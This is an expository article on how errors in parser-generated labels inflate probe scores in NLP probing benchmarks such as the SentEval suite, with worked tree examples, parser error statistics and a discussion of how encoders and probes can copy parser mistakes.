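# Label artifacts in probing benchmarks: how parser errors inflate a probe's score

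## Probes, encoders and labels made by a parser

In natural language processing, a probe is a small classifier that predicts a linguistic property of a sentence, such as its tense, from the vectors that a neural network produces. Many probing benchmarks use labels produced by a parser, a program that assigns a grammatical structure to a sentence. Parsers make mistakes, and when a probe repeats one of them, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as correct.

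### Encoders and probes

An encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) or into one vector per word. A single vector that represents the whole sentence is called a sentence vector, or sentence embedding. A recurrent encoder, for example, processes the words in order and updates a vector after each one, and the vector it has after the last word can serve as the sentence vector. Engineers train encoders for a task such as translation, and the training determines what numbers the encoder produces. Nobody decides in advance which number will represent tense, and inspecting the numbers won't show whether they encode tense at all.

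Probing tests whether an encoder's vectors contain information about a property such as tense. A researcher freezes the encoder, runs it on sentences already labeled for tense, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vectors alone. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, reason that if the classifier succeeds, the encoder must be storing "readable tense information". Because the method needs only the encoder's vectors, it can compare networks with quite different internals. Probing was invented for earlier encoders, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a standard tool for finding concepts such as refusal inside current language models.

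Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method more formally. A model *f* learns its own task from its own dataset and produces an intermediate representation of an input *x*. The probe *g* maps that representation to a property *z*, and is trained and evaluated on a second dataset of pairs (*x*, *z*). Belinkov points out that the probe's performance depends on all of these parts, including the second dataset. Wrong *z* values in that dataset therefore change the measured performance even when *f* stays the same, though it's easy to read the result as a fact about *f* alone.

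A probing task is a set of sentences with labels for one property, which researchers use to train and score a probe. The probe's score (*s*) is the share of test sentences on which its answer matches the benchmark's label. Its true accuracy (*t*) is the share on which its answer matches the correct label. When every label is correct, *s* and *t* are equal.

### Tags, trees and two kinds of label

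Several popular probing tasks ask about grammar, and their labels come from two sorts of annotation. A part-of-speech tag gives the grammatical class of one word: NNS for a plural noun, VBD for a past-tense verb. A constituency tree divides the sentence into phrases, those phrases into smaller phrases, and so on down to the words. Here is the tree for "The hobbits waited patiently", a sentence that Conneau and colleagues used in their conference slides:

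```
(ROOT
  (S
    (NP (DT The) (NNS hobbits))
    (VP (VBD waited)
        (ADVP (RB patiently)))
    (. .)))
```

Each pair of brackets is one node of the tree. The ROOT node contains the sentence (S), which consists of a noun phrase (NP), a verb phrase (VP) and the full stop. The noun phrase contains a determiner (DT) and a plural noun. The verb phrase contains the verb and an adverb phrase (ADVP), which consists of a single adverb (RB).

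A trained person can draw this tree or correct a draft of it, and any label based on that work is a gold label. Collections of these hand-made trees are called treebanks. A parser can also produce the tree. If a script computes a label from the parser's output and no human corrects it, that label is a parser label, or silver label. Gold and silver labels look identical in the data file, since the row for the hobbits holds the sentence and the tag NNS either way.

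Suppose the parser had tagged "hobbits" as a singular noun (NN) instead of a plural one (NNS). The benchmark would then mark the correct answer, NNS, as wrong and give a point to a probe that answered NN. A test item like this, where the probe gives the same wrong answer as the parser, is a copied error. A label artifact is the part of a probe's score that comes from errors in the labels rather than from the property under study. Its maximum size depends first on label accuracy (*a*), the share of parser labels that are correct.

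### From translation encoders to a suite of ten tasks

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on vectors for single words. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) applied the method to machine translation in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* Some older translation systems used explicit parse trees, but the neural systems that were replacing them received only strings of words. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether such a system learned English grammar as a by-product.

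In their first experiment, they trained an English-to-French system on 110 million tokens of bilingual text, then labelled 10,000 separate English sentences as active or passive. The encoder turned each sentence into a vector of 1,000 numbers. They used 9,000 of these vectors to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights each number and adds up the results. It predicted the voice of the other 1,000 sentences with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for always answering "active". When they repeated the experiment with an encoder trained only to reproduce its English input, accuracy was 82.7%, so a network apparently doesn't need to keep a sentence's voice in an accessible form to copy the sentence.

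They then widened the test to five labels. Three describe a whole sentence:

- voice, active or passive;
- tense, past or non-past;
- the top-level constituent sequence, which is the series of phrase labels just below the top of the tree, such as NP-VP or PP-NP-VP (PP is a prepositional phrase). They kept the 19 most frequent sequences as classes and put everything else into a class named "Other".

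The remaining two, the part-of-speech tag and the smallest phrase that contains the word, describe single words. Hand-written rules determined voice and tense from the sentence's constituency tree, so already in 2016 a probe's target was derived from a tree rather than directly from the sentence.

On voice and tense, the translation encoders scored roughly 95%, while the copying encoders stayed near the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. On the top-level sequence, every encoder beat that baseline, and the translation encoders scored well above the copying ones. Shi and colleagues also found that word-level labels were easier to predict from the lower of the network's two layers, and sentence-level labels, especially tense, from the upper one. Ten well-chosen units predicted voice and tense almost as well as all 1,000. As an upper bound, they included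 an encoder trained to output parse trees, and a parser had produced most of the trees it was trained on.

Conneau and colleagues included two of these tasks, tense and the top-level sequence, in their 2018 suite of ten. They took two more, on sentence length and on which words a sentence contains, from work by Adi and colleagues. They released the data publicly as part of SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors, hoping it would become a standard.

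### Why a parser supplied the labels

Probing benchmarks use parser-made labels mainly because a parser can label many sentences. Shi and colleagues trained on 9,000 sentences, which Conneau and colleagues believed had confined them to logistic regression. An encoder might store a property in a form that no weighted sum can recover but a classifier with several layers can. Such classifiers have many more parameters to fit and need many more examples, so Conneau and colleagues required that their tasks allow large training sets. They settled on 100,000 training sentences per task, with another 20,000 for validation and testing.

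Five of their ten tasks need grammatical annotation, for a total of 600,000 labelled sentences. By comparison, Shi and colleagues gathered 162,000 English sentences with hand-made trees from public treebanks, including the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank, OntoNotes and the English Web Treebank. They then added 8 million sentences that they ran through a parser.

Annotating the suite by hand would have taken more than 600,000 labels, because the suite needs balanced classes. A task with 20 equally frequent classes and 120,000 sentences needs 6,000 sentences of each class, including rare constructions. To find 6,000 examples of a rare construction, human annotators would have to label a much larger pool of sentences and discard most of them. With a parser, this extra labeling takes only computing time.

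Conneau and colleagues expected the suite to be relatively easy to extend to other languages because a program generates the tasks. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) supports this expectation. For that study, researchers translated four of the English sets into French and Chinese, including those for tree depth and top constituents, and recomputed the labels on the translated text.

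Conneau and colleagues had good reason to label their data with a parser. Labelling by hand at that scale was not realistic in 2018, and a smaller hand-labelled benchmark would have ruled out the probes they most wanted to train. But with parser labels, they could not be sure that any given label was correct.

### How Conneau and colleagues built the suite

The benchmark's sentences are 5 to 28 words long and come from the Toronto Book Corpus, a large collection of novels. They were sampled from a random portion of the corpus that an earlier project had already cleaned up.

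Next they ran the sentences through the June 9, 2017 version of the Stanford Parser, with the pre-trained PCFG model. A PCFG, or probabilistic context-free grammar, is a list of rewrite rules such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability attached. The parser looks for the tree whose rule probabilities have the highest product. *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing* (Klein and Manning, 2003) describes this model and reports an F1 score of 86.36%. F1 combines the share of the parser's brackets that are correct with the share of the correct brackets that the parser found. The parser's error rate was therefore public, and well above zero, when they built the suite. Besides the constituency tree, the parser supplied part-of-speech tags and dependencies, which are links between words that mark, for example, which noun is the subject of which verb.

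A fixed rule then turned each parse into a label. The five tasks that work this way are the following.

| Task | What the rule takes from the parse | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeDepth | Number of nodes on the longest path from the root to a leaf | Depths 5 to 12 | "The hobbits waited patiently": 5 |
| TopConst | Sequence of constituents directly below S | 19 frequent sequences, plus OTHER | "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine": ADVP NP VP |
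| Tense | Tag of the main-clause verb (VBD is past, VBP and VBZ are present) | PAST, PRES | "Dikoya is a village in Sri Lanka": PRES |
| SubjNum | Tag of the main clause's subject | NN (singular), NNS (plural) | "The hobbits waited patiently": NNS |
| ObjNum | Tag of the main clause's direct object | NN, NNS | "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine": NN |

The TopConst and SubjNum labels in the table come from slides by Conneau and colleagues. The other three come from applying the rules by hand to example sentences they use elsewhere. TreeDepth counts from ROOT, so the path in the hobbit sentence is ROOT, S, VP, ADVP, RB, which gives a depth of 5. Long sentences can be just as shallow. A 22-token example from Conneau and colleagues, ending in "my thoughts were my business", also has depth 5.

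The labeling rules use different amounts of the parse. TopConst uses only the constituents at the top of the tree, while TreeDepth depends on the full path to the deepest leaf. For SubjNum, the parser has to find the main clause, identify its subject and tag that noun correctly, and an error at any step can produce a wrong label.

The other five tasks are SentLen (which of six length ranges a sentence falls into), WC (which of 1,000 chosen words it contains), BShift (whether two neighbouring words have been swapped), SOMO (whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one) and CoordInv (whether two coordinate clauses have been swapped). Their labels don't come from a parse, though SOMO and CoordInv rely indirectly on tagging or parsing. The SentLen and WC labels depend only on the words in the sentence, and the other three record whether the builders altered it.

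Conneau and colleagues tried to prevent probes from using shortcuts. In Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, no target word occurs in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so a probe can't simply memorise that "waited" is past. Deep trees tend to come from long sentences, so for TreeDepth they used a structured sampling procedure to weaken that correlation. These are good controls for what a probe might pick up from words or length, but they don't remove wrong labels.

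The builders then balanced the classes to give each the same number of sentences, so that a probe would gain nothing by guessing the most common class. The balance is not exact for every task. Eight equal TreeDepth classes would give a majority-class baseline of 12.5%, but the paper reports 17.9%. Hugging Face's *Linguistic Probing Benchmark from SentEval*, a repackaged copy of the data, lists only seven depths, from 5 to 11, but seven equal classes would give 14.3%, which doesn't match either. SentLen has a smaller gap, with a baseline of 20.0% where six equal classes would give 16.7%. Anyone judging a TreeDepth score should therefore compare it with 17.9%.

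Conneau and colleagues divided each probing task into 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Their probe was a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, whose size and other settings they tuned on the validation set. For WC, which has 1,000 classes, logistic regression worked better. They probed encoders of three architectures, testing each architecture untrained and after training on each of seven tasks. One of the trained encoders, Seq2Tree, was trained to output trees from the same Stanford parser that labelled five of the probing tasks, and Conneau and colleagues judged its high scores on those five to be "probably an artifact".

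### The suite in later work

The data were still in use in 2025, when *MoLEx* reported all ten tasks for each layer of the language model RoBERTa. Like the original paper, *MoLEx* describes every set as equally balanced. A related Polish collection, IPI PAN's *SCWAD probing data*, which accompanies a 2019 conference paper, also has tasks for tree depth, tense and subject number, but it measures depth on dependency trees.

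Papers differ in whether they use the five parser-labelled tasks. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) leaves them out and probes language models layer by layer with the other five, SentLen, WC, BShift, SOMO and CoordInv. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026), in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, kept all five parser-labelled tasks but dropped BShift and SOMO, because half the sentences in those two sets are deliberately malformed and would parse badly. Their encoder needs good parses because it builds each sentence vector by working up a constituency tree, which it gets from benepar, a different parser from the one that assigned the labels.

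## What parsers get wrong, and why a model can learn it

A parser's mistake produces a wrong label only if it changes the part of the parse that the labelling rule uses. Correct bracketing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct label.

### From a wrong tree to a wrong label

Take an invented sentence, "The boy opened the letter with a knife." The boy used the knife, so "with a knife" belongs to the verb phrase. A parser might instead attach it to "the letter", as if the letter had a knife:

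```
Correct:
(ROOT
  (S
    (NP (DT The) (NN boy))
    (VP (VBD opened)
        (NP (DT the) (NN letter))
        (PP (IN with)
            (NP (DT a) (NN knife))))
    (. .)))

Wrong:
(ROOT
  (S
    (NP (DT The) (NN boy))
    (VP (VBD opened)
        (NP (NP (DT the) (NN letter))
            (PP (IN with)
                (NP (DT a) (NN knife)))))
    (. .)))
```

In the correct tree, the longest path is ROOT, S, VP, PP, NP, NN, a depth of 6. The wrong tree has an extra NP above the prepositional phrase, so its depth is 7 and the TreeDepth label is wrong. The main verb still has the tag VBD, so the Tense label is still PAST. The TopConst, SubjNum and ObjNum labels don't change either.

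Sometimes even the TreeDepth label is correct despite the parser's error. If the sentence continues "when he heard the bell", the deepest word is now "bell", at depth 8, so the position of "knife" in the tree no longer affects the label. The parser makes the same mistake as before, but all five labels are correct.

A second invented sentence is "Yesterday they put the lamp on the shelf." The verb "put" has the same form in the past and the present, and only "yesterday" shows that it is past here. If the parser places every bracket correctly but tags "put" as VBP (present) instead of VBD (past), the TreeDepth and TopConst labels are correct, but the Tense label becomes PRES.

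### The commonest errors

Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012), in *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, classified the errors of thirteen constituency parsers on 2,416 sentences from the Wall Street Journal. A count of wrong brackets, which is what F1 rests on, hides the cause of the errors, because one bad decision can spoil several brackets. In "He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", a parser that attaches "in 1986" to "Applied" makes one mistake and gets seven brackets wrong. Kummerfeld and colleagues therefore wrote a program that repairs the parser's tree by moving, adding and deleting nodes, and then sorts the repairs by type. These are the main types for the most accurate of the thirteen parsers, which had an F1 of 92.07%:

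| Error type | What is wrong | Occurrences | Wrong nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP attachment | A prepositional phrase hangs from the wrong node | 846 | 1,455 |
| Single-word phrase | A phrase node over one word is missing or superfluous | 490 | 490 |
| Clause attachment | A clause hangs from the wrong node | 385 | 913 |
| Modifier attachment | An adjective or adverb is in the wrong place | 383 | 599 |
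| Different label | A phrase has the right words but the wrong name | 377 | 754 |
| Unary | A node with only one child is missing or superfluous | 347 | 349 |
| NP attachment | A noun phrase hangs from the wrong node | 321 | 597 |
| NP internal structure | The grouping inside a noun phrase is wrong | 299 | 352 |
| Coordination | "And" or "or" joins the wrong phrases | 209 | 557 |

Another 655 errors did not fit any category. PP attachment, the error in the letter example, accounted for about a fifth of all wrong nodes and was the largest source of errors for every parser.

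Different types of parser error affect different probing tasks. Attachment errors inside the verb phrase mostly affect TreeDepth, as do single-word and unary errors. For example, if a parser left out the ADVP node over "patiently" in "The hobbits waited patiently", the depth would fall from 5 to 4, which is below the lowest TreeDepth class. A clause attached at the wrong level can add or remove a constituent directly below S, which changes the TopConst label. Coordination errors can do the same, and they can also make the Tense rule select the wrong verb.

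The unlexicalised Stanford parser, the design used to label the 2018 suite, had the lowest F1 of the thirteen, at 85.78%. PP attachment errors alone accounted for an average of 1.12 wrong brackets per sentence, and only 28.35% of the sentences got a completely correct tree. Most labels depend on a small part of the tree, so a tree with an error elsewhere can still give the correct label.

### Outside the news

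These parsers were trained on newspaper text, but the sentences in the 2018 suite come from novels. Kummerfeld and colleagues also tested their most accurate parser on other kinds of writing. Its F1 fell from 92.07% on news to between 83.95% and 85.20% on five kinds of fiction (general, mystery, science fiction, adventure and romance), 83.60% on humour and 81.18% on e-mail. Sentence length cannot explain the drop on fiction, because the fiction sentences were shorter, averaging 16 to 17 words against 23.5 for news. A disproportionate share of the extra errors came from coordination and clause attachment. Kummerfeld and colleagues did not repeat this test with the Stanford parser, but it was trained on the same kind of text and started from a lower score, so there is little reason to expect it to do better on novels.

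Parsers have improved a good deal since then, though much less on fiction than on news. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* that the best parsers reach an F1 of at least 95% on news. In their comparison, a strong parser built on the language model BERT and trained on news scored 92.07% on legal text, but 86.28% on literature and 84.32% on product reviews. The literature test set is fiction from Project Gutenberg that linguistics annotators parsed by hand (*Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing*, 2021). This much newer parser did about as well on fiction as the Stanford PCFG model did on news. Guo and colleagues raised the literature score to 87.50% by adding training trees whose words a language model had filled in.

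A change of text type seems to damage trees more than tags. *Out-of-Domain Evaluation of Finnish Dependency Parsing* (2022) reports a drop in the labelled attachment score, the share of words for which the parser finds both the right governing word and the right relation to it, of about 20 percentage points on tweets and nearly 26 on clinical text. The accuracy of part-of-speech tags fell far less. Yet when one of the 2018 suite's authors checked samples by hand, he or she estimated that the Tense labels were only about as reliable as the TreeDepth labels, at 85% and 84%. The Tense rule needs the right verb as well as the right tag, and a parser that misjudges which clause is the main one can supply a correct tag for the wrong verb.

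Parsers have similar trouble with speech. In *UD-English-CHILDES*, Yang, Ju and colleagues (2025) released 48,183 hand-corrected trees of conversations between children and their caregivers, along with about 1.2 million uncorrected trees from the parser Stanza. They estimated the quality of the uncorrected trees by running Stanza on the hand-corrected portion. The overall labelled attachment score was 83.3 according to their text and 84.2 according to their table. The score was 86.3 for the parents' speech and 81.2 for the children's.

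Yang and colleagues also list errors they repeatedly had to correct. Stanza often tagged fragments of words as punctuation, including "dat" in "OK Adam ride dat", and often tagged reduced determiners such as "de" as proper nouns. Because these errors recur, a classifier trained on enough of the tagger's output can learn them.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Suppose that 10% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong. If the errors were random, nothing in a sentence would indicate that its label was wrong. A probe would do best by always giving the correct answer, which would score about 90%. A weaker probe might occasionally match a wrong label by luck, but no probe could learn to do so.

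Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, all of them on past-tense sentences like "Yesterday they put the lamp on the shelf", because the parser tags every "put", "cut" or "hit" that follows a plural subject as VBP (present tense). A probe can learn that rule from the training labels. If it applies the rule to the test sentences and is otherwise correct, it scores 100%, but its true accuracy is 90%. A probe that had learned English tense correctly would score 90% on the same test and appear worse.

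How misleading a score is depends on whether the wrong labels follow a pattern, as well as on how many there are. Random errors lower a good probe's score, but a probe that reproduces patterned errors can score higher because of them.

We should expect a parser's errors to follow patterns, because the same version of a parser normally produces the same tree for the same sentence. Its errors are therefore a function of the words, whereas random errors could change if the sentence were labeled again.

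The Stanford PCFG model is also likely to make the same error on similar sentences because it is unlexicalised. Its rules for building phrases use grammatical categories and mostly ignore individual content words. "The boy opened the letter with a knife" and "The boy opened the letter with a stamp" have the same sequence of categories, so the parser will tend to attach both prepositional phrases in the same place, even though "with a knife" modifies "opened" and "with a stamp" modifies "letter". Kummerfeld and colleagues found indirect support for this in a second version of the Stanford parser, which combines the same grammar with a model of which words go together. Its F1 was 0.64 points higher, mainly because it did better on PP attachment and coordination, where the choice often depends on what the words mean.

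Still, an error that is predictable in principle may not be learnable in practice. A parser may assign nearly equal probabilities to two trees, and changing one distant word may change which tree it outputs. Errors like that will be effectively random for a small probe whose only input is a sentence vector.

The suite uses different verbs for training and testing, so a probe for Tense can't learn how the parser labels "put" from other examples of "put". It would have to learn the error from "cut" and "hit" and extend it to "put", which is possible if the encoder gives such verbs similar vectors. TreeDepth and TopConst have no comparable restriction. Some parser errors can therefore be learned and others are practically random, in proportions that differ by task. At least one encoder seems to have learned some of these errors, since Conneau and colleagues concluded that Seq2Tree had "learned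 to mimic the parser errors".

### A simulation with known correct labels

It's hard to measure how much patterned errors inflate a score on real data, because the correct labels are usually missing. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) avoided this problem by simulating data for which they knew every correct label. They were studying human annotators, not parsers, and they tested a rule of thumb in computational linguistics that a Cohen's kappa of 0.8 proves data are good enough and that values down to 0.67 are tolerable. Kappa was a common measure of agreement between annotators. It is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

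Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items. Each item had one of five correct labels and a single feature with five possible values. Each label's frequency was between 17% and 25%. They then corrupted the labels to imitate an annotator's mistakes and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items. They tested it on the other 1,000 items twice, first against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and then against the correct ones. For a probe, the first test gives the score *s* and the second gives the true accuracy *t*.

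They varied three things:

- the strength of the link between feature and label, in eight steps from weak to very strong (0.06 to 0.45 on Cramér's phi, a measure of association);
- the number of mistakes, with 200 versions of the data that ranged from a kappa of 0 to a kappa of 1;
- the kind of mistake, which was either random or an overuse of the rarest label.

When the label errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. It had learned the real relationship despite the noise, so some of its correct answers were marked wrong when scored against the corrupted labels. This effect was larger when the link between feature and label was stronger. The usual test therefore underestimated the network, even at very low kappa.

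With an overused label, the result reversed once kappa fell below a certain point. The network learned to overuse the same label as the simulated annotator, which raised its score on the corrupted test data. For a very strong link, this turning point was at a kappa of about 0.55, which most researchers would already have considered poor. For moderate and strong links, it fell in the range they considered tolerable. For a weak link, it could lie above 0.8, so data that met the strictest common standard could still produce a spuriously high score. A weak link gives the network little real signal to learn, so it can score well more easily by learning the annotator's habit.

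Reidsma and Carletta graph the size of the inflation but give no single figure for it. In the most extreme case their design allows, an annotator would give every item the rarest label, and a network that always answered with that label would match 100% of the corrupted labels and about 17% of the correct ones. The general pattern held when they replaced kappa with another agreement measure, and when they made the dataset larger or smaller.

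The simulation's results may not all apply to a parser-labelled benchmark. An overused label is a very simple pattern, which a network can exploit without looking closely at the item. But the classes in the 2018 suite are balanced, so a probe would gain almost nothing by guessing a label that the parser overuses. To copy errors in a balanced task, the probe has to learn which sentences the parser mislabels, which is harder, and the simulation doesn't show how often a probe would manage it. In both settings, though, an overall figure for label quality doesn't show which errors are harmless and which are harmful.

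Reidsma and Carletta propose a check for learnable patterns in annotation errors that uses only the items on which two annotators disagree. If the disagreements are random, one annotator's labels should show no association with the other's. An association suggests a pattern that a classifier could learn, although its absence proves little, especially in a small sample. One could compare a parser's labels with a trained person's in the same way. But the check is useless for tasks with two classes, such as Tense, because whenever one annotator chooses PAST and the other disagrees, the other must have chosen PRES, and vice versa, so the association is always perfect. For these tasks it would make more sense to check whether most errors go in one direction or involve the same few constructions. In complicated cases, Reidsma and Carletta recommend running a simulation like theirs with the suspected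 kind and amount of error.

### Parser labels in current research

Researchers still use parsers to label probing data. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) tested how well probes handle topics absent from their training data. They needed sentences sorted by topic, so they used a collection of 25,492 arguments about subjects such as gun control and nuclear energy. The collection has no grammatical annotation, so they used spaCy, a popular language-processing library, to label parts of speech, dependency relations and named entities (the names of people, places, organisations and so on). They chose its small English model, for which they cite an accuracy of 97% on parts of speech and 90% to 92% on dependencies, and an F1 of 85% on named entities. These are general figures for the model and were not measured on the arguments.

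Waldis and colleagues call the labels reliable for two reasons. Dependencies were hardest for their probes, followed by named entities and then parts of speech, as in earlier work. The gap between their accuracy and that of earlier studies also narrowed as they added training data. For BERT, accuracy on dependencies rose from 76.1% with 40,000 examples to 86.3% with 320,000, compared with 89% to 95% in the earlier studies.

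Neither observation is good evidence that the labels are correct. The order of the tasks is too coarse a test, since BERT scored 76.1% on dependencies, 85.2% on named entities and 89.2% on parts of speech. Copied errors could account for eight points of the named-entity score without changing that order. The order also doesn't hold for all the models. With GloVe, an older set of word vectors, named entities were by far the easiest of the three. The gap could narrow whether or not the labels are correct, because more training data would help a probe learn both English grammar and spaCy's consistent errors, and either would raise its accuracy. The agreement with earlier work does rule out labels that are close to worthless. To find out whether the labels contain learnable errors, someone would have to check a sample of the arguments by hand.

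This may matter less for the study's main result than for its absolute scores. Waldis and colleagues mostly compare the same models on familiar and unfamiliar topics, using labels from the same program for both. If copied errors inflate both scores equally, the inflation cancels out in the difference.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) depends on spaCy more heavily, because the parser supplies whole trees. The study finds that small phrases emerge in BERT's lower layers and the overall structure around the main verb in higher ones. The researchers trained and scored their probe against spaCy's parses of 50,000 Wikipedia sentences. They kept only sentences with a single clause and removed those in which spaCy had left a relation unclassified. That probably eliminated many clause attachment errors, but not errors with prepositional phrases. In one of their example sentences, "The film received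 positive reviews from critics", a reader could connect "from critics" with either "received" or "reviews". spaCy's choice determines both the reference tree and the group the sentence belongs to.

The practice has also spread to newer methods of interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's internal vector as a small number of active features, each meant to represent something a person can understand. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained probes on such features from the language models Pythia and Gemma to measure how much syntactic information the features preserve. Their labels were spaCy's part-of-speech tags for words in exam questions, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They call the tags a "proxy" for syntactic content, which is fair. Tags usually lose less accuracy than the rest of a parser's output when the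 type of text changes, so the risk is probably smaller here than with trees.

A parser can also affect how researchers interpret a probe, even when it doesn't supply the labels. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma write introductions to academic papers as a British or a Chinese author, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. The labels were correct because the researchers had assigned the roles. They then used Stanza to describe the words the probe responded to most strongly, and found, among other differences, more modifiers after the noun in the British texts. A prepositional phrase counts as such a modifier only if the parser attaches it to the noun, which is the decision parsers most often get wrong.

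It is hard to say how common parser labels are across the field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in language models. It finds that most research concerns phenomena that are relatively easy to study with current language-processing tools, especially in English, and that probing has become less common. Probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023.

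Some recent work uses labels from treebanks instead of parsers. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) takes its part-of-speech labels from GUM, an English treebank that covers many genres. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses the English Web Treebank for its grammatical probes of Pythia. A treebank has a fixed size, so it may contain too few examples of rare classes. The Pythia study kept only relations with at least 100 words in the training set and 10 in the test set, which left 30 of the 35.

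## How parser errors reach a probe's score

A probe can repeat a parser's mistake for three reasons, each with different implications for the encoder. The encoder may have learned the mistake from the parser's trees during its own training, the probe may have learned it from the benchmark's training labels, or the parser and the probe may have made it independently because the sentence is misleading.

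The sentence "Yesterday they put the lamp on the shelf" can illustrate all three. Suppose again that the parser tags "put" as present tense after a plural subject, so the benchmark's label is PRES, but the correct label is PAST.

The training data for an encoder that learns to output that parser's trees will include many sentences in which "put", "cut" or "hit" has the wrong tag. To reproduce the tag, the encoder has to store something in its vector that marks the verb as present tense, and the probe only has to read it. When errors reach the score this way, called the encoder route, a high score is good evidence that the vectors contain the parser's analysis, including its mistakes.

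Training an encoder to translate English into French, without any parses, encourages it to use the word "yesterday" and store the correct tense, because French has different forms for "they put" in the present ("ils mettent") and the past ("ils ont mis"). But the probe's training set contains sentences such as "Last night they cut the rope" with the label PRES. If the vectors also encode that the subject is plural and that the verb looks the same in both tenses, the probe can learn to answer PRES for such sentences. This is the probe route, in which wrong labels train the probe to override correct information from the encoder.

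A third encoder averages the vectors of the words in the sentence. The vector for "put" may resemble those of present-tense verbs, and a single "yesterday" may not outweigh it. A probe on this encoder could predict PRES even if a trained person had corrected every training label. This is the shared-cue route, because the parser and the probe both rely on the form of the verb. The probe's wrong answer matches the parser's wrong label and is scored as correct, so the score doesn't reflect the encoder's weakness.

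Parser errors can also reach a score by more than one route at once. For Seq2Tree, the same parser supplied both the encoder's training trees and the probes' training labels, so the probe scores alone can't show how much each route contributed.

### Encoders that learn from a parser

A tree can be written as a string of labelled brackets, and a network can learn to produce that string from a sentence much as it would learn to translate the sentence into French. In *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014) first trained a basic network on 40,000 hand-parsed sentences from the Wall Street Journal, but its F1 was below 70. They then parsed about 7 million news sentences from the web with BerkeleyParser, an established constituency parser, added about 90,000 sentences with hand-made trees, and trained the network on the combined set. It reached an F1 of 90.5 on hand-made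 test trees, compared with 90.4 for BerkeleyParser.

So a network can learn to parse about as well as a parser, almost entirely from that parser's output. The basic network had no attention, the mechanism that gives a network access to each input word's vector while it produces the output, so it had to produce the whole tree from the encoder's state at the end of the sentence. If the tree is good, most of it must be recoverable from that state.

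For this reason, Shi and colleagues left attention out of the parser-trained encoder that served as the upper bound in their study. The encoder was trained on the output of the Charniak-Johnson parser and reached an F1 of 89.6 on the Wall Street Journal test set, compared with 92.1 for the parser itself. The comparison slightly favors the encoder because its score covers only the 2,362 of 2,416 sentences for which it produced a tree that the scoring program accepted.

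Shi and colleagues also report the network's perplexity, which measures how uncertain it was about each next symbol of the tree and equals 1 when there is no uncertainty. Perplexity was 1.11 on the training trees, nearly all of which the parser produced, and 1.18 on hand-made trees from another part of the newspaper. A perplexity of 1.11 means that the network gave each next symbol in the training trees a probability of about 90% on average (a geometric mean). But the network had already seen those trees, so the gap between the two figures doesn't prove that it preferred the parser's analysis to the correct one.

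An encoder trained to reproduce a parser's trees gives a sensible upper bound if the probing labels are correct, since few other training tasks would more strongly favor storing grammar. If the same parser produced the labels, the bound is too high, because copying the parser's mistakes also raises the score. Shi and colleagues don't say which parser, if any, produced the trees behind their voice and tense labels. They compared whole trees against hand-made trees for Wall Street Journal sentences, so a copied mistake lowered the score in that test.

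Conneau and colleagues trained Seq2Tree using the recipe of Vinyals and colleagues, but with two differences that affect which errors it could learn. Vinyals and colleagues had replaced every part-of-speech tag in their training trees with "XX", which raised F1 by about a point, so their network could not have learned BerkeleyParser's tagging errors. Seq2Tree's training trees kept their tags, and three of the suite's tasks (Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum) take their labels from tags. Seq2Tree's training sentences also came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, whereas the probing sentences come from novels. To copy an error in the benchmark, Seq2Tree had to learn it from parliamentary speeches and carry it over to fiction. That seems plausible for mistakes that depend mostly on grammatical categories, but less so for mistakes tied to particular words.

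### Why equal F1 does not prove equal errors

The F1 scores of 90.5 and 90.4 don't show that the network of Vinyals and colleagues had become a copy of BerkeleyParser. F1 measures how many brackets are right, not which ones, so two systems can each get a tenth of them wrong but make different errors.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained five networks with attention on only the 40,000 hand-parsed sentences and combined their predictions. This ensemble scored 90.5 as well. The network trained on BerkeleyParser's trees may have reached that score by copying the parser, but the ensemble never saw those trees, so the score alone doesn't show copying. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked what it meant to match the parser that had produced the training data. Vinyals and colleagues replied that they meant only that the F1 scores were similar, and that they had not compared the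 network's output with the parser's.

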